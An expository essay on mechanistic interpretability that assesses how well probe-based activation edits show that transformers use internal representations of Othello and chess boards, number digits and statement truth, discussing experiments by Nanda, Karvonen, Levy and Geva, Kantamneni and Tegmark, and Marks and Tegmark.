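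No published test appears to report its results separately for black's turns and white's turns, but the pooled scores are still informative. Nanda and colleagues added the same "mine" vector whichever side was to move. If that vector had stood for "black", adding it to a black disc on white's turn would have left the board unchanged, with an error near the null baseline of about 2.7. With half the positions on white's turns, the average error could hardly have fallen below 1.4. It was 0.10, so either the vector works for both sides or the benchmark contains almost no positions from one of them. The second possibility is unlikely, but a breakdown by side would rule it out with little extra work. An even better test would add a fixed "black" vector on every turn as a control, which should work for one side only.

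The probe scores lead to the same conclusion. Let u_B be the direction that points to "black" on black's turns and u_W the direction that does so on white's turns. A linear colour probe fitted on both sides' turns reads along u_B + u_W, and a mine/yours probe reads along u_B − u_W. If the two directions were unrelated, both probes would work. The colour probe can fail completely only if u_W is close to −u_B, as the mine/yours hypothesis predicts. The argument is weaker if the colour probe fails only partly, and an accuracy of 75 per cent looks like partial success.

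### What the colour probe's 75 per cent consists of

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board a classifier can predict from only a summary of the moves, without the network. The classifier's accuracy gives a baseline for judging the probes. The richest summary records whether each square has been played, by which player, and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

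Garg ran Li and colleagues' network on 1,000 random games, took eight positions from each, and fitted linear probes on the summary, the activation, and both together.

| Information given to the linear probe | Accuracy, black/white/empty | Accuracy, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of placements | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activation | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding the activation | −0.001 | 0.180 |

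(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The linear colour probe adds nothing for someone who already knows who placed each disc. Most of its accuracy probably comes from empty squares, which have the same label in both schemes. A constant guess is right 46 per cent of the time on these positions, which is about the share of empty squares. A probe that identified every empty square and labelled each disc black or white at random with equal odds would score 46 + 27 = 73 per cent, close to the 74.5 per cent that Garg found. Empty squares are also easy for the network to identify, since a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy directly after the first layer's attention.

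The linear mine/yours probe recovered about 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so its directions must carry the effect of the flips. A nonlinear colour probe recovered 45 per cent, which is a lower bound because Garg used only about 4,700 training positions per square, far fewer than the original work. Still, the mine/yours probe did much better with the same small sample, as one would expect if the nonlinear probe has to learn the multiplication.

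The gain of 0.180 depends on the choice of summary. Garg notes that a summary with rough rules for flipping discs would raise the floor and shrink the gain. The analysis also doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe reads. It is useful for the edits mainly because it shows that no rival linear description of the discs works nearly as well.

### Many vectors pass the same test

Settling the label still leaves a wide choice of vectors. Chawla and colleagues could edit one game's boards with another game's directions, although the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.67.

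Suppose the later layers read ownership along a direction r of length 1, and the reading must rise by 2 to turn "yours" into "mine". Adding αq, where q also has length 1, raises it by α(q·r). With α = 2, only q = r will do. With α = 5, any q with a cosine of at least 0.4 will do, which includes every direction within 66 degrees of r. A direction with a cosine of 0.67 needs α to be about 3. A large edit therefore accepts a wide cone of directions, and its success says only that the chosen one lies somewhere inside. (The multiplier of 5 in the real experiment applied to probe vectors that need not have length 1, and at all eight layers, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

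Some of the difference between the two games' directions is real, not noise in the probes. Chawla and colleagues also paired standard Othello with a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. The directions for these games had a cosine of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. At the last layer, they differed most on the squares where the disc's colour most often differs between the games, and the probability of a different colour explained 95 per cent of the variation between squares. So the network represents the two games differently in a way that the edit score does not detect.

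The same network has a separate mechanism for choosing between the two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues traced it to the MLP of layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP that follows it. They tested it on move sequences legal in both games and measured the probability given to moves legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 0.48 of that probability. Pushing the mechanism one way raised this share to 0.68, and pushing it the other lowered it to 0.01. In a related experiment, a push at layer 5 moved the predictions substantially towards NoMidFlip but barely changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board.

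Lee and colleagues provide another reason for caution about "the" direction. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. They trained a probe with a shared structure instead. It learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each state, and converts the activation into a small matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

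r_sᵀ B f_c

This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state. It reached about 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. To edit a disc, Lee and colleagues calculated how B should change when the square goes from its old state to the new one, then found the smallest change to the activation that would change B in this way. The errors were near zero, as with the separate directions.

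The two edits generally use different vectors. One moves the activation along the direction a probe uses to read a square, while the other is designed to produce a particular change in the decoded board. These vectors would be parallel if the rows of the map from activation to B were at right angles and equally long, but they need not be. The probes do not really conflict, since the linear directions that Lee and colleagues derived from a full-sized version of the structured probe matched the separately trained ones almost perfectly. But successful edits cannot show whether the network stores 192 unrelated directions or combines a code for squares with a code for owners.

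A researcher could narrow the choice by shrinking the edits to find the smallest multiplier at which each candidate vector works. In the example above, that would be 2 for the matching direction and about 3 for the other. Neither Chawla and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report this comparison.

### Why an edit at one layer fades

Most of these edits act at several layers because later layers otherwise restore the original board state. Those layers may be using information from before the edit, but Nanda and colleagues suggest that they may also compensate for the edit. Other researchers have observed this behaviour in language models and call it the Hydra effect.

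An edit can fade without self-repair. Suppose each of the eight layers adds −0.5 to a disc's coordinate. After layer 4 the coordinate is −2, and a reflection changes it to +2. If the remaining four layers still add −0.5 each, the coordinate ends at 0. Under self-repair, the later layers would respond to the edit by moving the coordinate further towards its old value than they do in an ordinary run. Comparing what each later layer adds with and without the edit would distinguish the two explanations. Chawla and colleagues list both single-layer tests and possible compensation among their open questions.

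*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* suggests that several layers write the board and several read it. If so, the need for repeated edits doesn't count against the claim that the network represents the board. The paper also suggests that a better method might edit every position at a single layer, so that later attention heads have no copy of the old board to read. But this method would be hard to apply to a board that no game can reach, because such a board has no history and therefore no correct values for the earlier positions.

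If a researcher resets a coordinate after every layer, success shows only that the network's output follows the coordinate when it is held in place. It doesn't show which layer normally supplies the value, or how much the network would rely on it without the resets.

### Where a single edit works

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time. They took a partial game and two legal next moves, ran the network on the game with the second move, and changed the activation so that a mine/yours probe would decode the board that results from the first move. If the network used the edited board, its predictions should resemble those it makes after the first move. They measured this resemblance as the cosine similarity of the output scores, averaged over 50 games, and compared it with the similarity before the edit.

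The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers they had essentially no effect, even though the probe was 99.5 per cent accurate there. The network has probably computed its moves by then, so the probe can still read the board, but the board has little further effect on the output. The attention patterns fit this account. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 attend mainly to one player's moves, either those of the player about to move or the opponent's, while only about a fifth of the heads in layer 7 do.

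These heads also suggest why ownership is a convenient variable for the network. Players usually alternate, so a head that attends to every second earlier move collects one player's moves. The same pattern works on every turn for tracking "mine" and "yours", but to track a single colour, the head would have to switch each turn between the current player's moves and the opponent's.

The success of single-layer edits may be compatible with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that an edit must cover enough layers, because the two tests use different standards. Boards that differ by one move usually share many legal moves, and the cosine similarity used to test single-layer edits can rise when the predictions change only partly. The top-N error count is stricter because it requires the right moves to outrank the wrong ones. A single-layer edit may therefore move the output in the right direction,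 but not far enough to pass the stricter test.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes on one-layer networks were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of the full-sized network (90.8 per cent), yet editing the decoded board hardly affected the predictions. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. They conclude that shallow networks do not use the board they encode. The one-layer result may not support so strong a conclusion. If they edited the layer's output, only the final conversion into move scores remained, and that step is too simple to work out which lines of discs make a move legal. The edit would then have had little chance of success, whatever the layer used.

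### Endgames

The decline in late games could mean that the network finds its moves in some other way once the board fills up. To test this directly, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly for each position. They also applied the network's output weights to the activation at every layer to find the earliest layer at which the top-N moves were all correct. If the network always computed the board first and then used it to find the moves, the correct board should never appear at a later layer than the correct moves.

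From about move 30, the moves sometimes came before the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Part of the effect could come from the strict standard for boards, which required all 64 squares to be correct. A probe that is right on 99 per cent of squares, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only 53 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser standards, one requiring only 90 per cent of the squares and the other only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The pattern remained, so the strictness of the first standard is unlikely to explain it.

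Late in the game, few squares are empty, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move than earlier. A network could plausibly predict legal moves fairly well in these positions by combining "empty" with simple facts about the neighbouring squares, without representing the whole board.

Edits to the board still worked. On 1,000 positions after move 30, adding the probe directions left an average of 0.112 errors against a null baseline of 1.988, a reduction of 94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent on the general benchmark. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may contain several parallel mechanisms, or it may compute an early guess by a simple method and then use the board to refine it in later layers.

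Both explanations fit the edits, which added vectors at many layers. Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer and found weaker effects late in the game. I suspect much of the difference comes from the size of the intervention, since a board variable pushed hard enough can control the output even where it normally has less influence. The 0.112 is good evidence that the later layers can still turn a changed board into moves in the endgame, but much weaker evidence that they normally compute moves that way.

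### Rules that work on a few squares

Research on individual neurons shows the other mechanisms more concretely. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each MLP neuron's activity with a small decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, such trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

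They tested the rules by switching neurons off. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares, either of which would make a move there legal, and set to zero the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. They then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second. The table leaves out the 12 squares next to the centre, where the method worked less well.

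| Effect on the legal move | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter for the patterns that their rules describe. But in almost two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability after the neurons were removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms contribute to the same predictions.

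The rules use "mine" and "yours", which fits the rest of the evidence but isn't independent support for those labels, because Singh and colleagues did not give the trees black and white as alternative inputs. A tree using colours would also have to test whose turn it is, and with only four tests per path it would probably do worse. Fitting both kinds of tree would be a simple way to compare the labels without any edits.

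Some of the rules that build the board are only approximately right. Singh and colleagues describe an early-layer neuron that Lin and colleagues identified in 2024. When the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs, this neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent, meaning the player who just moved. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move. If A4 was legal because of a different line, the discs in this row may not have changed, and other neurons will have to correct the result.

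Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot update the board one move at a time, because a 60-move game would need about 60 layers. It has to combine information from many moves in parallel, and a record of the latest flips may be only part of that information. This helps explain why subtracting the "flipped" direction only partly succeeded in changing the board.

### Success with several mechanisms at work

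An edit can produce a perfect top-N score even when part of the prediction does not depend on the edited coordinates. In Nanda's examples, the log probability is about −2 for a legal move and −11 for an illegal one, a difference of 9. Suppose the ownership coordinates supply 6 of those 9 points for one move, and a shortcut that does not use them supplies the other 3. An edit that makes the move illegal but removes only the 6 points lowers its log probability to about −8. The move is still about 20 times as probable as an ordinary illegal move, but it ranks below every legal one, so it adds no error to the top-N score.

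In an ordinary run, the two routes lead to the same prediction, so the output does not show how much each contributes. The edit makes them lead to different predictions, and the score shows which route has more influence at the chosen strength. To estimate each route's share, researchers would need to make edits of ordinary size and measure how far the probabilities move, including how much of the old prediction remains.

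*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls a world model, such as the board in Othello-GPT, causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output as expected, and causally complete if it entirely determines the output. The paper says that when such conditions hold only approximately, the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. Its example is Othello-GPT, which has a board but also uses brittle heuristics. The edits are good evidence that the board is causal, but they don't establish that it is causally complete.

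Completeness implies that two games that reach the same board with the same player to move should produce the same predictions, which researchers can check without edits. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games fails this check. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games passed. But any reliable method of finding the legal moves would pass, whether or not it used the ownership coordinates.

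## The same test on chess boards and on numbers

The clean Othello results came from networks trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same linear edits gave poor results on a network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the network had too few human games to learn from, so he turned to chess, which has billions of games online.

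### Piece labels tied to the side to move

Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games. Their only input was the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time. After training, 99.6 per cent of the 8-layer model's moves and 99.8 per cent of the 16-layer model's were legal.

His linear probes sort each square into 13 classes, six piece types for each player plus "empty". To carry over the mine/yours labels from Othello, he fitted one set of 64 probes on white's moves and another on black's. The best probes classified 99.1 per cent of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained copies.

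These scores don't show that mine/yours labels are better than colour labels, because within one player's moves both divide the pieces in the same way, as they do in Othello. A colour probe fitted on both players' moves, or a comparison of the directions in Karvonen's two sets of probes, could show which label fits better, but he reports neither.

### Erasing a piece

The edit removes a piece that the network is about to move. If the network would next move its pawn from C2 to C3, Karvonen subtracts the "my pawn" direction for C2 from the residual stream and leaves the game record unchanged. He then samples five moves and checks whether they are legal on a board without that pawn. He does this for 5,000 positions.

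| Network | Legal on the edited board (%) | Legal on the real board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |

The null baseline is about 41 per cent because an unedited network often still moves the missing piece. The edit removed 84 per cent of the illegal moves in the smaller network and 87 per cent in the larger one.

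An edit that only made the network avoid moving the chosen piece, without changing the network's representation of the board, could score nearly as well, because most of the remaining moves would be legal on both boards. The last column of the table helps to rule this out. In the larger network, 92.0 per cent of the edited moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4 per cent on the real one, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the edited board. A network that merely avoided moving the chosen piece would almost never play such a move, for example moving a queen from D3 to C2 when its own pawn still stands on C2 in the real game. For the smaller network, the minimum is 8.6 per cent.

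These figures come from edits at four layers of the smaller network and five of the larger one, with the layers and the size of the edit chosen for the best result. Karvonen also edited the smaller network one layer at a time. From the first layer to the eighth, the share of legal moves was 7.7, 23.0, 47.6, 73.4, 85.5, 77.2, 56.8 and 42.5 per cent. Editing the fifth layer alone worked almost as well as editing four layers, so repeated edits matter less in chess than they did in Othello. Editing the first layer gave a much lower share than no edit, which suggests that it damaged the network. Editing the last layer gave about the same share as no edit, as in Othello.

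Nanda had suspected that edits would work better if they set the coordinate to a fixed value. Karvonen tried a version of this, choosing the size of each edit so that the probe's output for the piece reached −10. This did one or two percentage points worse than subtracting the same vector every time. When he searched for a size that worked in each position, the share of legal moves rose to about 98 per cent, but that search uses the correct answer. As a side effect, erasing the C2 pawn made the probes' outputs for the other pawns less distinct.

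### Raising and lowering the players' skill

A network that predicts human moves can do better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict white's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Its average error was 150 points. Even a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215, because most players in the data have similar ratings and guessing near the middle works well. He therefore trained a new probe to classify players as below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger network, against 69.3 per cent on an untrained one.

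For the edit, he mostly used the mass-mean direction, which is the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. The table gives the edited networks' win rates over 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

| Network and starting position | No edit (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
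|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The falls in playing strength are weak evidence because many kinds of damage make a player worse, although Karvonen kept only edits that left more than 98 per cent of moves legal. The gains are stronger evidence because an edit is much less likely to improve a player by accident. The large gains after random openings also fit a simple explanation, that the network responds to random moves as it would to weak players' moves and predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill.

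But the rules of chess don't specify a correct move for "the same position with stronger players", so this result can't be checked as exactly as it could be against a list of legal moves. A direction that represented "no blunders so far" would probably raise the win rate in the same way. The result is evidence that the network uses some variable related to the quality of play, but it doesn't show that this variable is the players' rating.

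### A dispute about the chess boards

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and reached a much more negative conclusion, that the boards their probes read have no causal role in most of the networks.

They tested this by playing against the networks. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the networks relied on the board as the probe decodes it, this opponent should have led them into illegal moves. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it caused an illegal move in 54.1 per cent of games, compared with 67.3 per cent for an opponent that moved at random. An opponent that looked for positions where an illegal move was likely caused one in 97.2 per cent.

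Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. In a network trained on 16 million human games, only 19 per cent of them were. The network played the rest even though they were illegal on the probe's board too.

None of these tests edited an activation, and all the probes read the last layer. Karvonen's edit had no effect there either, though it worked well in the middle of the network. The same limits apply to their third piece of evidence, that the changes to the last activation that would most affect the probe are almost at right angles to those that would most affect the next move. A network that used the board in earlier layers and then left it in the residual stream would show the same pattern. The illegal moves are harder to explain this way. They suggest that even if the board influences the move, it does not fully determine it, much as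 in Othello.

### Digits on circles

A sum has only one right answer. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from language models' mistakes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Most mistakes get a single digit wrong, often not the last one. This suggested to them that the models represent digits separately, so they changed the target from a number's value to its digits.

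They placed each digit t on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

The digit 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, so its target is (−0.309, −0.951). The probe is still linear, since it computes each of the two coordinates as a weighted sum. If it returns (−0.25, −0.80), the angle is about 253 degrees. Dividing by 36 gives 7.02, which rounds to 7. The circle also places 9 next to 0, as in counting.

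The probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole value on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

That last comparison is not quite fair. Ten positions on a circle are 36 degrees apart, so a digit probe can be off by almost 18 degrees and still give the right digit. With 2,000 positions, the margin is only 0.09 degrees, so a model could represent the value quite well and still fail the test. The other bases are a better control, because a probe for base 9 or 11 needs about the same precision as one for base 10. Accuracy in most other bases was 20 per cent or less, which is good evidence that base 10 is special.

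Opposite points on the circle are five digits apart, so reversing the signs of both coordinates turns 7 into 2. Doing this for the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Levy and Geva gave Llama the prompt "375+0=", edited the number's activation at layer 3, and checked the answer. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number (%) | Exact or close (%) |
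|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15 | 47 |
| Tens | 10 | 50 |
| Units | 15 | 50 |

The null baseline is zero, because the unedited model repeats the original number. Replacing the number with a random one would give the right answer 0.1 per cent of the time. Pushing along the direction of a linear probe for the whole value succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases. This counts only exact matches, however, and an edit might often produce a number close to the target.

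An answer counts as "close" if its error is roughly no larger than a mistake of one in the edited digit would cause. This standard is loose for hundreds, where it allows an error of up to 100 and a random number would pass about 19 per cent of the time. A random number would pass only about 0.3 per cent of the time for units, so the 50 per cent there is far more impressive.

The edits were also very large. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Even so, the edits usually failed to produce the exact result. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may have passed some information on before layer 3.

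### Replacing a number with a fitted helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) model the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and eight other terms, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair describes a circle. A circle combined with steady movement along a line makes a helix, so this model is a helix with four circles. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the one with T = 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99.

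The test replaces the activation with this formula:

1. Fit the weights on the activations for numbers from 0 to 99.
2. Run the model on a prompt with a different first number, such as "20+15=" when the target is "37+15=".
3. Replace the activation at the first number with the formula's vector for 37.
4. Measure how much the score of the answer 52 rises.

The rest of the original activation is discarded, so anything the formula misses cannot help. One baseline, whole-state patching, inserts the real activation for 37. The other two, like the formula, describe the number with nine terms. One uses the nine principal components along which the activations vary most, and the other uses the powers of a from a to a⁹. The table shows how much each method raises the right answer's score in the model GPT-J, at the best layer for that method.

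| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

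On addition problems, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the full effect, compared with 74 per cent for the principal components and 37 per cent for the powers. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything. Removing the helix's directions also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. However, the helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that it leaves out.

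The 86 per cent measures a rise in the score of the right answer, which need not become the model's top answer, so it is not a success rate. When GPT-J gets an ordinary addition wrong, its answer is off by exactly 10 in over 70 per cent of cases. A patch that transferred the last digit but not the tens digit would therefore still raise the score of 52, as well as the scores of 42 and 62.

The helix may also explain why so many of Levy and Geva's edits were only close. Adding 5 turns an even number into an odd one, and vice versa. If their edit reversed the circle for T = 10 but left the one for T = 2 unchanged, an edited 7 would point to 2 on the first circle and to an odd digit on the second. The odd digits nearest to 2 are 1 and 3, both off by one. This is only a guess, but if it is right, most of the near misses for the units digit should have the wrong parity, which is easy to check.

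### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly supported the periodic representations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes built from sines and cosines worked well across six models, though this result concerns only decoding. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for different digit positions and used interventions to confirm that they contribute to the answer.

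In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same base-10 features in calculations with months. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and later convert 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. A probe can find such a circle at the word "August", but at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs, the circle is missing from the position that produces the answer.

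The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The sums 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different numbers, so the copied variable was the sum, not the month.

They also edited the sum directly, using circles fitted only on addition problems. This moved the answers to the intended months on average, but the edit had to be scaled up by a factor of 10 and largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Switching off 28 neurons at layer 18, which needs no such scaling, lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The weekday results deserve less weight because Feucht and colleagues had to choose which number stands for Monday after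 seeing what worked, and they settled on 5 for one experiment and effectively 2 for another.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periodic patterns, with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, even in how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM at all. These results weaken arguments based only on such peaks, but not the evidence from edits.

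### How easily a wrong variable could pass

The same chess move can be legal on many different boards, so an edit can score well while getting much of the board wrong, as long as the errors don't affect the sampled moves. An exact answer in the digit test requires the right change to one digit and no change to the other two, so it is much stronger evidence about what the edit changed, even though only 10 to 15 per cent of the edits produced one. That low rate does count against the claim that these circles control the answer by themselves.

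Even when an intervention has a single right answer, it can't distinguish between two variables that both predict that answer. In Levy and Geva's account, the angle for the tens digit stays the same from 70 to 79 and jumps by 36 degrees from 79 to 80. On the helix's circle with T = 100, the angle increases by 3.6 degrees with each number. Half a turn adds 5 to the tens digit on Levy and Geva's circle and 50 to the number on the helix's, so both predict that 375 becomes 325.

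Here ordinary activations are more informative than the edit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the T = 100 circle in GPT-J without any number ending in 3, then checked where the omitted numbers fell. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, as expected if position changes smoothly. If the circle encoded only the tens digit, 93 and 95 would have landed on the same spot.

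## Steering language models along truth directions

In a game or in arithmetic, the rules determine what the model should output after an edit. A similar test is possible for truth if the prompt asks whether a sentence is true, because changing the model's internal representation of the sentence from "false" to "true" should change its answer from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran this test on the LLaMA-2 language models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They found that probes with very similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well their directions changed the answer.

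### Statements and the place to edit

Marks and Tegmark used templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements that place a city in a country, translate a Spanish word into English, or compare two numbers. They used whole-state patching to find where the model holds the information it needs to answer. The prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and recorded how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

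In the 13-billion-parameter model (13B), three groups of activations mattered. The first was over the name of the city and probably encodes which city it is. The last was at the end of the prompt, where the model's output weights already turn the activation into words like "true". The middle group was over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. A full stop has no content of its own, so Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the model gathers information about the whole statement there, including whether it is true. They fitted their probes and made their edits in this group.

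### "True" and "closely associated"

A probe fitted only on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" can separate true statements from false ones by detecting whether the city and country are closely associated. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false. This is a likely reason earlier truth probes failed on sentences with "not".

The model's activations fit the same account. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite one. Some layers later the two directions are roughly at right angles, and later still they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association and later something nearer to truth.

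Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

x = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence is negated. The product τp is +1 for both sentences about Paris, so it behaves like close association. It has the same form as m = s × c in the Othello model.

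On affirmative statements alone, p is always +1, so τ and τp are the same label. The average true activation minus the average false activation is then 2(t_G + t_P). On negated statements, this difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Pooling equal numbers of both gives 2t_G because the t_P terms cancel. Fitting on statements together with their negations therefore targets truth.

The re-choosing differs from Othello's in that Marks and Tegmark changed the data rather than the label. The statements were labelled "true" or "false" from the start. Both variables are also linearly decodable here. Bürger and colleagues found that t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P classified affirmative statements well but got nearly every negated one wrong.

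To test whether the model uses t_G or t_P, a researcher could add the same vector to its activations on false affirmative and false negated statements. Adding 2t_G should change the model's answer to TRUE for all of them, while adding 2t_P should do so only for the affirmative ones, if the answer depends on t_P at all.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, came close to such a test, although their task concerns agreement with a premise instead of factual truth. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false. The answer depends on whether the premise and claim have the same polarity, which is again a product of two signs. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions so that swapping activations along them between runs produces the wanted output. Swapping in activations from a run where both sentences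 have flipped polarity should reverse the answer if the directions carry the claim's own polarity, but leave it unchanged if they carry agreement.

On every control, interchanging the polarity of the claim gave the predicted answer at least 77.0 per cent of the time in Phi-4 Mini and 88.1 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Doan and colleagues also report effective directions for agreement. Polarity and agreement therefore seem to be separately editable, at least with 64 learned directions for each variable. Editing along 64 directions is much more flexible than adding one truth vector.

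A truth direction that works across topics may also be poor for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares general truth directions with domain-specific ones. Steering along most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, while steering along the general ones made it less truthful. Even the successful edits seemed to strengthen correct answers the model already favoured, and did not turn wrong answers into right ones.

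### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark tested their directions on Spanish translations, which none of the directions in the table below had been fitted on. They added the direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. For each statement, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Call the average of this difference D_T for unedited true statements and D_F for unedited false ones, and mark the averages after an edit with a star. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap between D_T and D_F that the edit covers:

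false to true: (D_F* − D_F) / (D_T − D_F)

true to false: (D_T − D_T*) / (D_T − D_F)

Suppose D_T is +0.6 and D_F is −0.4, a gap of 1. If the edit raises the average for false statements to +0.45, it covers 0.85 of that gap, so the NIE is 0.85. The null baseline is zero by construction. Because the NIE is an average of probabilities, a value of 0.85 could come from a large shift on every statement or a complete shift on most of them, so it does not mean that 85 per cent of the answers changed.

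With only two possible answers, an edit can score well just by destroying information. If it left true and false statements with the same average output, the two NIEs would add up to exactly 1, for example .5 and .5. In general their sum is

1 + (D_F* − D_T*) / (D_T − D_F)

so it exceeds 1 only if the edited false statements end up looking truer than the edited true ones. A complete exchange would give 2.

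| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
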